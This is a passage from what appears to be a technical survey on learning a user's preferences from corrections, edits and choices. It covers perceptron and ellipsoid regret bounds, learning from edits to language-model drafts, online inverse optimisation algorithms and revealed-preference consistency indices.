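Shivaswamy and Joachims then tested the perceptron on simulated users. In the search experiment, the user looked at the top ten results and moved the five most relevant to the top, based on relevance labels from Yahoo. In the film experiment, the user replaced each recommended film with one they rated a point higher, based on the MovieLens dataset of a million ratings. No linear utility function fits this data perfectly, so the regret levelled off above zero, as the slack term predicts.

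In both experiments, the perceptron had lower regret than a ranking support vector machine trained on the same kind of corrections. On the search data, the perceptron took about 30 minutes to run, compared with 20 hours for the support vector machine. When the simulated users instead followed a linear utility function exactly, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raised the regret by much less than a factor of ten. With α at 0.1, the users only had to achieve a tenth of the possible gain, but they often achieved more.

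### Counting the user's edits

Regret measures how bad the proposals are, but a user may care more about how much work it takes to fix them. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) studies an expert who improves a solution, such as a delivery route, through a series of small edits. The expert makes only edits that raise utility by at least κ, and stops when none are left.

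With the perceptron, the expert makes at most 2R‖w‖/(κ√T) edits per round on average over T rounds. Goetschalckx and colleagues also multiply each update by the number of edits the expert made, so the learner adjusts most after its worst proposals. This limits the total to 4R²‖w‖²/κ² edits, however many rounds there are. For R = ‖w‖ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the total is at most 400 edits.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound on regret. With a new feature in each of 400 rounds, every mistake adds exactly 0.1 to the regret and the expert makes 400 edits. With more than 400 rounds, each mistake adds less than 0.1, so the expert doesn't correct it.

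Weighting updates by effort worked best in most of the simulations. It did worse when the first few problems needed a lot of edits, because the learner's weights changed so much that later corrections took a long time to bring them back. Limiting the expert's edits per problem removed most of this disadvantage.

### Stepping in only when the loss is large

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that a human supervisor tolerates small faults. The human steps in only when the agent's behaviour falls short of the best by more than ε, and then shows it the best behaviour.

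In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a reward to each state of the world, and the agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a person act and infers the reward function.

Observing someone in one task isn't enough to identify their reward. Suppose someone always cycles to work along the river. They may enjoy the view, hate traffic or want to pass a particular bakery, and any of these rewards could make the river route the best one. Watching the same commute for a year wouldn't reveal which reward is correct. The agent can plan that commute without knowing the reason, but it would need to know it to plan a route in another city.

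Amin and colleagues therefore divide the reward into a known part that differs between tasks, such as a reward for parking a car, and an unknown part that stays the same, such as the driver's wish not to box in the neighbouring cars. The human acts on the sum of the two. Because the known part has fixed units, the learner can find the scale of the unknown part. Only a constant added to every state's reward remains undetermined, so Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at zero.

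If the learner can pick the tasks, it gives the human two actions in every state: stay there for good or move to the reference state. Suppose the unknown reward of a state is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. When the learner adds a task reward of 0, the human stays, so the unknown reward is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5 the human leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 the human stays, so it is at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the range for every state at once, so seven are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are. But the human has to make more decisions per demonstration as the number of states grows. With 1,000 states, each demonstration contains 999 decisions.

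If the learner can't pick the tasks, it may never find the rewards. But it can limit the number of times the human has to step in. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the true reward vector, and it proposes the best policy for the vector at the centre. When the human shows a better policy, the learner keeps the half of the ellipsoid in which that policy beats its own, and draws the smallest new ellipsoid around that half. Each correction reduces the volume by at least a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown rewards. Vectors very close to the truth always survive, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the number of corrections is at most

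2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε)

An opponent who chooses the tasks can force on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about d.

The perceptron argument also implies that the human steps in at most 4R²‖w‖²/(α²ε²) times. The table compares the two bounds under Amin and colleagues' scaling, assuming no task rewards and a human who always shows the best option.

| Unknown rewards | Allowed loss ε | Ellipsoid method | Perceptron |
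|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,060 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,570 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 14.3 million | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 18.9 million | 40 million |

The ellipsoid method is better when there are few unknowns and the user is strict, and the perceptron is better when there are many unknowns and the user is lenient.

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can choose the task rewards but not the environment. This learner can recover the unknown rewards only if the available policies differ in every direction. For instance, if every route to work passes the bakery equally often, the learner cannot find out what the bakery is worth to the cyclist, whatever task rewards it chooses.

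A real human would probably demonstrate one run of the task rather than a whole policy. That run should start from the state where the agent made its mistake, since a run from the beginning might never reach it. The outcome of a single run also depends partly on chance, so the learner has to average over many runs, which increases the bound by a factor of about 1/ε².

### Learning from edits to a draft

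People correct drafts from writing assistants all the time. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a language model infer a user's preferences from edits to its drafts, and tested it with GPT-4 simulating the user. Their method didn't change the model's parameters, but later researchers have used edits to train the model itself.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the regret bound to any learner that ranks pairs of options, including neural networks. Their algorithm proposes a draft, treats the user's edited version as better, and updates the model with DPO. An expert model simulated the user. The learner improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of a summary.

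They also trained models on ordinary comparisons, in which the learner wrote both drafts and the user only picked the better one. GPT-4 preferred summaries from this training to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained on corrections. Corrections can show the learner something better than anything it would have written. In this test, though, the corrections came from a model already trained for the task, and most users don't edit that well.

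Learning continued even when about 40% of the corrections made the text worse. The bound helps explain this, because slack depends on how much worse bad corrections make the text as well as how common they are. When Tucker and colleagues' simulated user made a bad correction, it returned the best of the texts that were worse than the draft, so the mistakes were probably mild.

An edit can teach a learner in three ways, as Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out. The learner can imitate the edited text, treat it as preferred to the draft, or use the amount of editing as a cost and try to reduce it. Their theory assumes a balance equation:

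(chance of editing y into y′) / (chance of editing y′ into y) = π(y′)/π(y)

Here π is the ideal model, which gives better texts a higher probability. The equation implies that the edited text and the draft follow the Bradley–Terry model. Misra and colleagues also assume that the user turns any draft into the best possible text with probability at least γ.

For all three methods, the number of edits needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall. Imitation also has an error of roughly 1 − γ times the distance between the original model and the ideal one, and more data doesn't remove it. If users fix only the spelling, a model that imitates them will spell perfectly but still write badly. Learning from preferences avoids this error, but the edits have to cover the ways drafts can differ. Learning from the amount of editing works best when a simple function predicts how much a draft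 will need.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods and two combinations of them on summaries and emails. A language model again played the user, either a strong user who fixed everything they disliked or a weak user who fixed only some of it. After training on past edits, each learner wrote 200 texts for a strong user. The table gives the average number of words changed per word of the draft.

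| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several models, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

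As the theory predicts, imitation helped much less when the edits came from a weak user. For summaries, it was hardly better than no training. Weak edits harmed preference learning less, but when the edits came from a strong user, preference learning produced worse summaries than no training did.

The last method trains a model with each of the three methods above it and gradually favours the one whose output the current user edits least. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it was never more than 0.159 behind the best method in any column, the smallest such gap of any method. The largest gap for the single combined objective was 0.161, and that difference is too small to separate the two methods with three runs each.

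### Poor proposals that the user accepts

These results for language models all come from simulated users. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) used a similar task with both GPT-4o and people. Each participant edited summaries to suit an audience, such as children watching television. One learner ignored the edits, one saw the last five edits as examples, and one kept a list of inferred preferences.

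With GPT-4o as the user, both learners that used the edits needed only one correction to beat the learner that ignored them, and then they stopped improving. With people, only the learner with the list improved between the first and the tenth summary. But all eight people in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, and they may have been getting tired. Success was measured by how closely the draft resembled the edited version, so a user who gave up on editing would raise the score even if the learner had not improved.

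People also rated how suitable each draft was, and these ratings correlated only weakly with how little they changed it (r = 0.37). Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 of the 64 people who finished because they had left the first summary unchanged, and another 18 because they had taken less than five minutes. A writing assistant in everyday use can't exclude such users, and it would treat any draft they left unchanged as one they approved of.

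The perceptron learns nothing from an accepted proposal. If it proposes bread every day and the user doesn't bother to ask for coffee, the user loses 0.22 a day indefinitely. The regret bound still holds, but its slack term alone is 0.22, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Amin and colleagues say that a fault the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That may be reasonable for the wording of an email, but it is less reasonable for a clause missing from a contract.

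Seeing a draft can also lower the user's standards. Gröner and Chiou discuss the concern that people anchor on the draft and settle for an acceptable version, even though they would have written something quite different from scratch. Asking them to write from scratch would avoid this but defeat the purpose of the assistant.

### Edits that fix only the surface

Suppose a draft falls short of what the user wants by 1.0, with typing errors accounting for 0.05 and a muddled argument for 0.95. If the user corrects only the typing errors, the learner soon stops making them. The user then makes no more edits, and the learner never finds out about the muddled argument.

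Even a substantial edit may not show what the user wanted. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, the learner correctly noted that a user had shortened the summary a lot, but it didn't record the summary's length before and after the edit, so its later summaries were no shorter.

Simulated users edit differently from people. For the children's audience, texts edited by GPT-4o averaged 157 tokens, while those edited by people averaged 88. GPT-4o's texts were also easier to read and had a less varied vocabulary. A learner tuned on such a simulated user may work poorly for people who mostly delete text.

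### Features the learner doesn't have

Sometimes the user's corrections are accurate, but the learner can't represent the reason for them. Suppose coffee is worth 0.52 to the user in the morning but only 0.10 in the evening, and the learner knows only which good it is proposing. In the evening it proposes coffee, and the user returns bread. The next morning it proposes bread, and the user returns coffee. The two updates cancel out, so the learner is back at zero. If it breaks ties in favour of coffee, it will be wrong every time, with an average loss of 0.21.

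In *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017), the learner checks after each correction whether any weights fit all the corrections so far. If none do, it asks the user to explain the latest one. In the example, this happens after the second correction, because coffee would have to be worth both more and less than bread. The learner asks why the user prefers coffee this time, and the user replies that they like coffee in the morning. The learner then adds "coffee in the morning" as a feature with a weight of zero and continues with the perceptron. After three more corrections, it proposes coffee every morning and bread every evening.

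The regret bound for this method has an extra term, (1/(αT)) Σ η_t, where η_t is the part of each correction's gain that comes from features the learner lacks. Each useful answer reduces this term. When Goetschalckx and colleagues hid some features from the learner in their experiments, no weights could bring the expert's edits down to zero.

In a simulated task with 50 features, Teso and colleagues' learner started with two features and took 41 rounds and about 30 features to reach zero loss for the median user. A learner that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds, and learners limited to a fixed set of 80% or fewer never reached zero loss. The simulated users usually named a feature that mattered, but real people may not know why they prefer something. The learner also needs a way to turn the user's explanation into a feature it can compute.

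One careless correction can make the data permanently contradictory, and the learner may then ask why in every round, though Teso and colleagues didn't see this in their simulations. The learner may also ask too rarely, which is harder to notice. Corrections involving many features rarely contradict each other, as with purchases of many goods. With d features, some set of weights will fit up to d corrections if none of the feature differences is a combination of the others. A learner with 1,000 features could therefore lack the one that matters and see 1,000 corrections before it had any reason to ask.

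## Recommending from a new menu each round and seeing what the user picks

A navigation service suggests one route, then sees which one the driver takes. A driver who knows the area takes their favourite route whatever the service suggests, so the suggestion has no effect on what the service learns. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, call this problem contextual recommendation. Others call it online inverse linear optimisation, because the learner infers the user's linear utility function from their best choices.

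In each round, the learner sees a menu and recommends one option, and the user takes the option with the highest utility w·x. The recommendation affects only the learner's regret, unlike in coactive learning, so the learner gets the same information as a passive observer.

The bounds below hold even if an opponent designs the menus. Unless stated otherwise, they assume weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, so a single recommendation loses at most 2.

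### Why total regret can stay bounded

A learner can keep its total regret below a fixed limit forever without finding the weights. Suppose it needs to learn only the weight of coffee, which is 0.52, and every menu offers the choice from the earlier binary search, between a unit of coffee and a mixture of all three goods worth c. The learner keeps an interval that contains coffee's weight and acts as if the weight were the midpoint.

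| c | Interval before the round | Midpoint | Recommendation | User takes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Mixture | Coffee | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.755 | Coffee | Mixture | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.75 | 0.63 | Coffee | Mixture | 0.08 |

The learner makes a mistake only when c lies between the midpoint and the true weight. The user's choice then removes more than half of the interval, and the loss is at most the length of what remains. The total loss is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, however many rounds there are.

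After these three rounds, the learner knows that the weight is between 0.51 and 0.60. If every later menu has c below 0.51 or above 0.60, the learner will make no more mistakes, but it will also never find out whether the weight is 0.52 or 0.58. The error in its estimate can hurt the user only when it leads to a wrong recommendation, and the user's choice from that menu then reduces the error. There may still be infinitely many mistakes, since an opponent can keep offering values of c closer to 0.52, but the losses from them shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

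A similar inequality holds with many features. Suppose the learner's estimate is ŵ, it recommends a, and the user takes b. The learner preferred a, so ŵ·(b − a) ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the loss gives

w·(b − a) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(b − a)

The loss is therefore at most the estimate's error along the direction in which the two options differ. With many features, correcting the estimate in one direction may leave it wrong in others, and most of the research is about how to correct it in every direction without too much loss.

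### Methods whose regret grows with the number of rounds

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017 (recounted in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026). They used gradient descent, which moves the estimate a small step in the direction b − a after each round, and proved that the total regret grows no faster than √T. The preference perceptron makes nearly the same update. If the user always takes the best option, α = 1 and the perceptron's total regret is at most 2√T. This bound is 2,000 after a million rounds and keeps growing.

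Gollapudi and colleagues keep the whole version space. Each time the user rejects a recommendation, the learner can cut the version space with a plane through its current estimate. If the estimate is the centre of gravity, the cut removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume. But a small volume doesn't guarantee a small error, because the version space may be long and thin, and the items on the next menu may differ along its length.

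Their solution is to thicken the version space by 1/T in every direction before finding the centre. If the version space is at least 50d/T wide in the direction a menu tests, a cut reduces the thickened volume by at least 10%. That volume starts at no more than 2^d times the volume of the unit ball and can't fall below that of a ball of radius 1/T, so there can be only on the order of d log T such cuts. The remaining rounds together add regret of at most order d.

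The same paper gives a bound that doesn't grow with T for a learner that uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the version space. But this bound is on the order of d^(2d+2), where d is the number of features, so it is about 10²² for ten features. Gollapudi and colleagues don't know whether the method is really that bad.

In 2025, Sakaue, Tsuchiya, Bao and Oki got a d log T bound with much less computation by using a second-order update. Their learner keeps a matrix that records which directions the past choices have tested, and it takes shorter steps in those directions than in new ones. By early 2026, the known bounds for arbitrary menus either grew with T or were exponential in d. Oki and Sakaue had a bound of order d log d, but only for menus with a special structure, such as every possible choice of three goods out of ten.

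### Voting among candidate utility functions

In August 2026, Dewasurendra's *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* gave the first bound for arbitrary menus that is polynomial in d and doesn't grow with T. The method extends a rule that Joshi and colleagues devised for a finite set of candidates. This simpler case shows how the method works.

Suppose the user's utility function is one of N candidates, and each starts with 1/N votes. In each round, a candidate's votes count in full toward each option with the highest utility under that candidate, even if several tie. The learner recommends the option with the most votes. After seeing what the user chose, the learner does the following.

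- It removes the candidates that didn't vote for the user's choice.
- It doubles the votes of those that voted for the user's choice but not for the recommendation.
- It leaves the others unchanged.

The total number of votes never increases. Let A be the votes of the candidates that supported only the user's choice, and B the votes of those that supported only the recommendation. The recommendation won, so A is at most B. Doubling adds A votes, and the removals take away at least B.

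The true utility function always votes for the user's choice, so the learner never removes it. Its votes double every time the recommendation is not a best option. After M mistakes it has 2^M/N votes, which can't exceed the total of 1, so

M ≤ log₂ N

If the candidates are the 5,151 possible weight vectors in whole hundredths, the learner makes at most 12 mistakes. It works without detecting whether a recommendation was a mistake. This matters because when a user picks something other than the recommendation, the two options may be equally good for that user.

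When the weights can be any real numbers, the learner can use a grid of candidates, but a grid with spacing ε leaves a loss of up to about ε in every round. The best fixed spacing gives d log T again. Dewasurendra's learner therefore uses grids at every scale, and all their candidates vote together. A candidate on a fine grid votes only for options that score very close to the best under its weights, while one on a coarse grid also votes for options that are somewhat worse.

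For ten features, the learner's loss exceeds half its largest possible value in at most 36 rounds, a quarter in at most 47, and an eighth in at most 58. Each halving of the threshold adds only about 11 rounds, so the total loss converges. With the usual scale, the total loss is at most about 9.2d + 6, or 98 for ten features.

The number of candidates grows roughly as T^d, so the method is practical only when there are very few unknowns. It also doesn't estimate the weights. The option with the most votes may not be the best for any single utility function, so the method can't explain its recommendation with an estimate of what the user values.

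### An efficient method, step by step

A month later, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieved regret of order d with little computation. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt. The learner keeps an estimate p of the weights, which starts at zero, and a matrix H, which starts as the identity. In each round it does the following.

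1. It recommends the option with the highest p·x. If the user takes this option, nothing changes.
2. Otherwise, it subtracts the features of the recommendation from those of the user's choice and scales the result to length one. Call this direction v.
3. It computes s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v). This is 1 if the learner has never explored the direction v, and it shrinks as the learner explores it more.
4. It adds (τ/s)vvᵀ to H.
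5. It adds αH⁻¹v to p, using the new H.

Here α = 1/(2√3·d) and τ = 1/(6d). For three goods, α is about 0.096 and τ about 0.056. The table shows four rounds with our user, whose weights are (0.52, 0.30, 0.18).

| Round | Menu | Estimate (coffee, bread, fruit) | Recommendation | User takes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A unit of coffee, bread or fruit | (0, 0, 0) | Fruit | Coffee | 0.34 |
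| 2 | Half a unit of coffee, or a unit of bread | (0.06, 0, −0.06) | Coffee | Bread | 0.04 |
| 3 | A unit of coffee, bread or fruit | (0.02, 0.08, −0.07) | Bread | Coffee | 0.22 |
| 4 | A unit of coffee, bread or fruit | (0.09, 0.02, −0.06) | Coffee | Coffee | 0 |

The correction in round 2 overshoots and makes the learner rate bread above coffee, which causes the mistake in round 3. By round 4 the learner has the right order, though its weights are still very different from the user's.

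To bound the regret, Cai and colleagues track the squared distance between the estimate and the true weights, D² = (p − w)ᵀH(p − w). Let r be the error of the estimate along v, which is at least half the loss. They show that each update changes D² by at most −αr + α²s². Since D² starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative,

α × (sum of all r) ≤ 1 + α² × (sum of all s²)

The regret is therefore bounded if the sum of all s² is.

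With a single feature, H is a number h, and s² = 1/h. The older second-order methods add about the same amount to h in each round, so h grows in proportion to t and s² shrinks like 1/t. Their logarithm comes from the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like log T over T rounds. Dividing by s in step 4 makes h grow like t², so s² shrinks like 1/t² and its sum over the rounds converges.

For d features, Cai and colleagues prove that the sum of all s² is at most 4d/τ, or 24d². The right-hand side of the inequality is then at most 3, so the sum of all r is at most 6√3·d. The regret is at most twice that, or about 20.8d. For ten features this is 208, which is worse than Dewasurendra's 98, but each round takes only on the order of d² arithmetic operations, plus the search for the best option on the menu.

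The problem may also be easier than the number of features suggests. If a shop describes its goods by 1,000 features but the options on its menus differ in only k directions, a variant of the method keeps the regret below 84k, even when k isn't known in advance.

### Reaching the √d limit

No learner can keep its total loss below √d in general. The proof, like that of the √T lower bound for corrections, uses an opponent who tests a new feature in every round. If each weight is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, the learner is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d for each mistake, so over d rounds it loses √d on average.

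Cai and colleagues point out that telling the learner its loss after each round wouldn't help against such an opponent, because the learner has to guess each weight before it has any evidence about it.

Sakaue reached this limit in September 2026 with a method called matrix weights. It also combines comparisons at many scales, but it replaces Dewasurendra's lists of candidates with matrices that act on polynomials in the d weights. For 100 features, the coarsest scale needs polynomials with about 4.6 million terms, while the coarsest list of candidates can have up to 9^100 entries. Each method's regret depends on the logarithm of its number, which is about 15 for the polynomials and 220 for the list. The learner then solves a linear program to find a random mix of options that no single option beats on the current scores.

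This settled how regret must grow with d, but it didn't provide a practical way to achieve that rate. Computation in each round may grow as (dT)^d. The proven bound on the expected regret is 2²¹√d, or 6.6 million for ten features, although Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant.

In October, Gupta and colleagues got to √d by changing Cai and colleagues' efficient method, which takes steps of order 1/d. If all the user's weight is on one feature and every menu tests that feature, the estimate needs on the order of d rounds to reach that weight, and most of these rounds incur a substantial loss. Longer steps would help, but they require larger additions to H. In the original method these additions are permanent, and each one makes the remaining error count for more in D², so they have to stay small.

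Gupta and colleagues make larger additions but revoke each one when the estimate has moved far enough along its direction. If they never revoked them, the estimate would get stuck. In the example with one important feature, each step would be 8/9 as long as the one before, and all the steps together would cover at most 3/√d. The estimate has to move a distance of 1, so with ten or more features it would never arrive. When the learner revokes an addition, most of what that addition had added to D² cancels out, so steps of length 1/(3√d) are safe. The total regret is then at most

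(51/4)√d

For ten features, this is about 40, compared with a lower limit of 3.2. Colosseum, an automated research system built on Gemini 4, produced the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

The perceptron's bound of 2√T is smaller than the new bound until about 41 rounds per feature, or 406 rounds for ten features.

The scale of the feature vectors needs checking before anyone applies these numbers to a shop. If a basket can contain up to one unit of each of ten goods, its feature vector can have length √10, not 1. The errors r then sum to at most (51/8)√10, or about 20, and two baskets differ by at most √10, so the total regret is at most about 64. Because the weights sum to one, the worst possible recommendation loses 1, so this bound is equivalent to about 64 completely wrong recommendations over the user's lifetime.

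| Method | Order of total regret | Bound for ten features | Computation per round | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √T | grows with T | d | Bärmann and colleagues |
| Centre of gravity | d log T | grows with T | polynomial in d and T | Gollapudi and colleagues |
| Second-order update | d log T | grows with T | d² and a projection | Sakaue and colleagues |
| Voting at every scale | d | 98 | about T^d | Dewasurendra |
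| Variable metric | d | 208 | d² | Cai and colleagues |
| Matrix weights | √d | 6.6 million | up to about (dT)^d | Sakaue |
| Variable metric with revocation | √d | 40 | d² log T on average | Gupta and colleagues |

Gupta and colleagues' method still gets slower as the number of rounds grows. Nobody knows whether a learner can achieve √d with per-round computation that depends only on d.

These results also apply when the menus come from a fixed source. After watching m choices, a learner can stop updating and use one of its m past estimates, picked at random, for all later menus. Its expected loss on a new menu is at most the total regret divided by m. For ten features, Gupta and colleagues' bound gives an expected loss of at most 0.1 after about 400 menus.

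### Users who don't take the best option

A driver may overlook a road closure or take a wrong turn. In November 2026, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, measured such mistakes by the total utility D that the user loses by not taking the best option. Compared with what the user actually took, the learner's recommendations lose at most of the order of

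√d + d^(1/4)·√D

in total, and the learner doesn't need to know D. Suppose there are ten features and the user loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, so that D = 100. With constants set to one, the learner falls behind the user by at most about 21, or 0.002 per round. Compared with the best options, its total regret is at most 121, because it may inherit the user's own losses.

Sakaue's method builds on that of Gupta and colleagues. A setting ε between 0 and 1 controls how much the user's mistakes can harm the learner, and the regret is at most of the order of √d/ε + εD. A small ε limits this harm but slows learning. The best value of ε is √(√d/D), which gives the formula above. Since D is unknown, the learner runs several copies of the method with different values of ε and combines their estimates. It adds a new copy with half the previous ε in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

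Earlier second-order methods had a similar guarantee, but with d log T in place of √d. If the weights are known to be non-negative and sum to one, as in our shop, √d drops to log(d + 1), as long as the options on a menu differ by no more than a fixed length. This doesn't contradict the lower limit of √d, because the opponent in that argument uses negative weights.

The learner can do better than the user it learns from, though these bounds don't guarantee it. Dewasurendra tested a version of the voting method on the ten people with the most ratings in a MovieLens dataset of 100,000 film ratings. In each of 256 rounds, the menu contained ten films the person had rated, and the learner saw which one they had rated highest. A model with two features per film, fitted to the ratings beforehand, defined the person's true utility. By this measure, the learner did better than all ten people. Its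 recommendations lost a total of 3.5 in utility on average, compared with 14.8 for the people's own top-rated films.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The fitted model may be wrong about which film a person likes best, in which case the test counts the person's real preference as a mistake. The learner also had to estimate only one number per person, with the rest of the model given, which is much less than a real recommendation system would have to learn.

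### What this means for partial corrections

The proofs of Cai and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues require only that the user's choice b be at least as good as the recommendation a, that is, w·(b − a) ≥ 0. Strictly α-informative corrections meet this condition because they achieve at least a share α of the possible gain. The same learner can therefore learn from a user who improves on its recommendations without finding the best option.

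In that case, the bound of Gupta and colleagues limits the total utility that the user gains by making corrections. This gain is at least α times the total regret, so

total regret ≤ (51/4)√d / α

For ten features and α = 0.5, the limit is about 81 for any number of rounds. The perceptron's bound on total regret, 2√T/α, exceeds the limit after 406 rounds, and that number of rounds doesn't depend on α.

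This agrees with Shivaswamy and Joachims's √T lower bound, because d = T in their example, so √d and √T are the same.

Some corrections may also fall short of the share α. The slack in a round limits how much worse the correction can be than the proposal, so the total slack can replace D in Sakaue's bound. The total regret is then at most on the order of (√d + total slack)/α. The perceptron's bound has the same slack term, so the new methods remove the growth with T but don't reduce the harm from careless corrections.

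### When the user looks only at the learner's list

All of this depends on the user finding better options without the learner's help, but many people look only at what a service shows them. Gollapudi and colleagues study a learner that offers a short list and a user who takes something at least as good as the best option on it. A user who never looks beyond the list satisfies this condition, but if the list has only one option, such a user always takes it and the learner learns nothing from the choice.

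Longer lists help less than one might expect. Suppose a menu contains 1,000 films, including one known to be fairly good and an unidentified one that the user would love. If the learner lists the fairly good film and one other, the user nearly always picks the fairly good one, and the learner rules out only the other. The films' features may not speed up the search, because with enough features, an opponent can arrange the films so that the learner can infer almost nothing about the others from a dislike of one.

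The number of options in such a menu can grow exponentially with d. Gollapudi and colleagues prove that the regret can then also be exponential in d, or proportional to T if there are too few rounds for it to grow that large. This holds even for some lists whose length is exponential in d.

The user in this example isn't α-informative for any α above zero, because when the list omits the film they would love, they gain nothing even though they could gain a lot by looking further. The bound of order √d/α therefore doesn't apply.

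Gollapudi and colleagues address this by having the learner list the option it considers best together with H − 1 random ones from a menu of A. The random options include the user's true favourite with probability at least (H − 1)/A, and when they do, the learner gets the same information as it would from a user who searches the whole menu. The expected regret is at most A/(H − 1) times the bound for such a user. With ten features, 1,000 films and lists of 11 films, Gupta and colleagues' bound rises from 40 to about 4,000.

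Lists matter much less when the user searches the whole menu. In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues gave a learner that offers a list of on the order of d⁴ options. Its regret, which counts only the gap between the user's favourite and the best option on the list, is at most on the order of d² log d. Gupta and colleagues' learner now has a smaller upper bound on regret with a single recommendation.

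## Checking whether the person chooses as the model assumes

Every bound so far depends on an assumed link between what the user values and what they choose. Some bounds assume that the user always takes the best option, and others assume that the user's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the assumed link is wrong, more data may only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong weights, so a designer should test the assumption on the user's own choices.

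### Looking for contradictions in purchases

Suppose coffee costs 1 and bread costs 2, and a user spends 5 on one coffee and two loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and the user spends 5 on two coffees and one loaf. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 4, so the user could have bought it and had money left to add to it. If the user likes having more of everything, the first purchase implies that they prefer the first basket and the second implies that they prefer the second, so no increasing utility function fits both purchases.

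The two purchases therefore violate GARP, the consistency condition in Afriat's theorem. That test only gives a yes or a no, so Afriat proposed an efficiency index in 1973. It treats the basket q_t bought on day t as preferred to another basket q_s only if q_s would have been clearly cheaper:

p_t·q_s ≤ e × p_t·q_t

The index is the upper limit of the values of e between 0 and 1 at which no contradictory loop remains. In the example, each basket cost 4/5 of what the user spent in the other week, so the index is 0.8. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that some increasing utility function then makes each purchase at least as good as anything that cost up to 80% as much. A basket that cost 90% as much might still have been better.

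Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that an index of 0.8 should not be read as a sign that the user wastes 20% of their income, although many economists read it that way. That reading seems to work in our example, where buying each basket in the other week would have cost 8 instead of 10. But Echenique gives another pair of baskets that cost 1 each and would have cost 0.8 and 0.5 at each other's prices. Swapping these two purchases would have saved 35%, yet the index is still 0.8 because breaking a loop at one point is enough.

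The index also doesn't measure how often users contradict themselves. Echenique describes two shoppers who each have two sets of tastes. One uses the same set in nine periods out of ten, and the other switches every period. The index is 0.8 for both. The Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of purchases that fit together without a contradiction, would be 0.9 for the first shopper and 0.5 for the second.

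Andrews points out that the efficiency index can be 1 even when the purchases fail the test. For example, a user buys two coffees when coffee and bread both cost 1. Then bread goes up to 2, and the user pays 3 for one coffee and one loaf, although two coffees would have cost 2. The two baskets cost the same at the first prices, so any e below 1 discards that comparison and removes the loop. Andrews proves that the probability of failing the test with an index of 1 is zero if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the user always spends the whole budget.

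### A high score needs a benchmark

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, calculated the index for 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China, using two years of monthly spending on meat and vegetables. The average was 0.946, where 1 is perfect consistency. They then kept each customer's 24 monthly budgets, shuffled which month's spending shares went with which budget, and recalculated the index 10,000 times. Only 23% of the customers had a real index higher than at least 95% of their shuffled ones.

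The same people took part in an experiment where they divided money between two risky assets. In the experiment, 77% passed the shuffling test, although the average index was about the same as in the supermarket, at 0.941. A customer's index in the experiment was uncorrelated with their index in the supermarket, so a designer can't assume that users who choose consistently in a short experiment also shop consistently. Some of the supermarket failures may come from the data. Each month's meat purchases combine many products, and Chen and colleagues found that the season, the time of day and discounts all affected consistency.

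Simulated users can make these tests look easier to pass than they are for people. Andrews cites a study in which GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 on budgets with two goods, higher than people scored in similar experiments.

### Why passing doesn't show that the model predicts

Purchases that pass the test fit some utility function, but the learner's model may not include that function. Someone who always spends half their budget on coffee and half on bread never violates GARP. But a linear model predicts that they will spend the whole budget on whichever good gives them more value for money, so it gets their basket wrong nearly every day.

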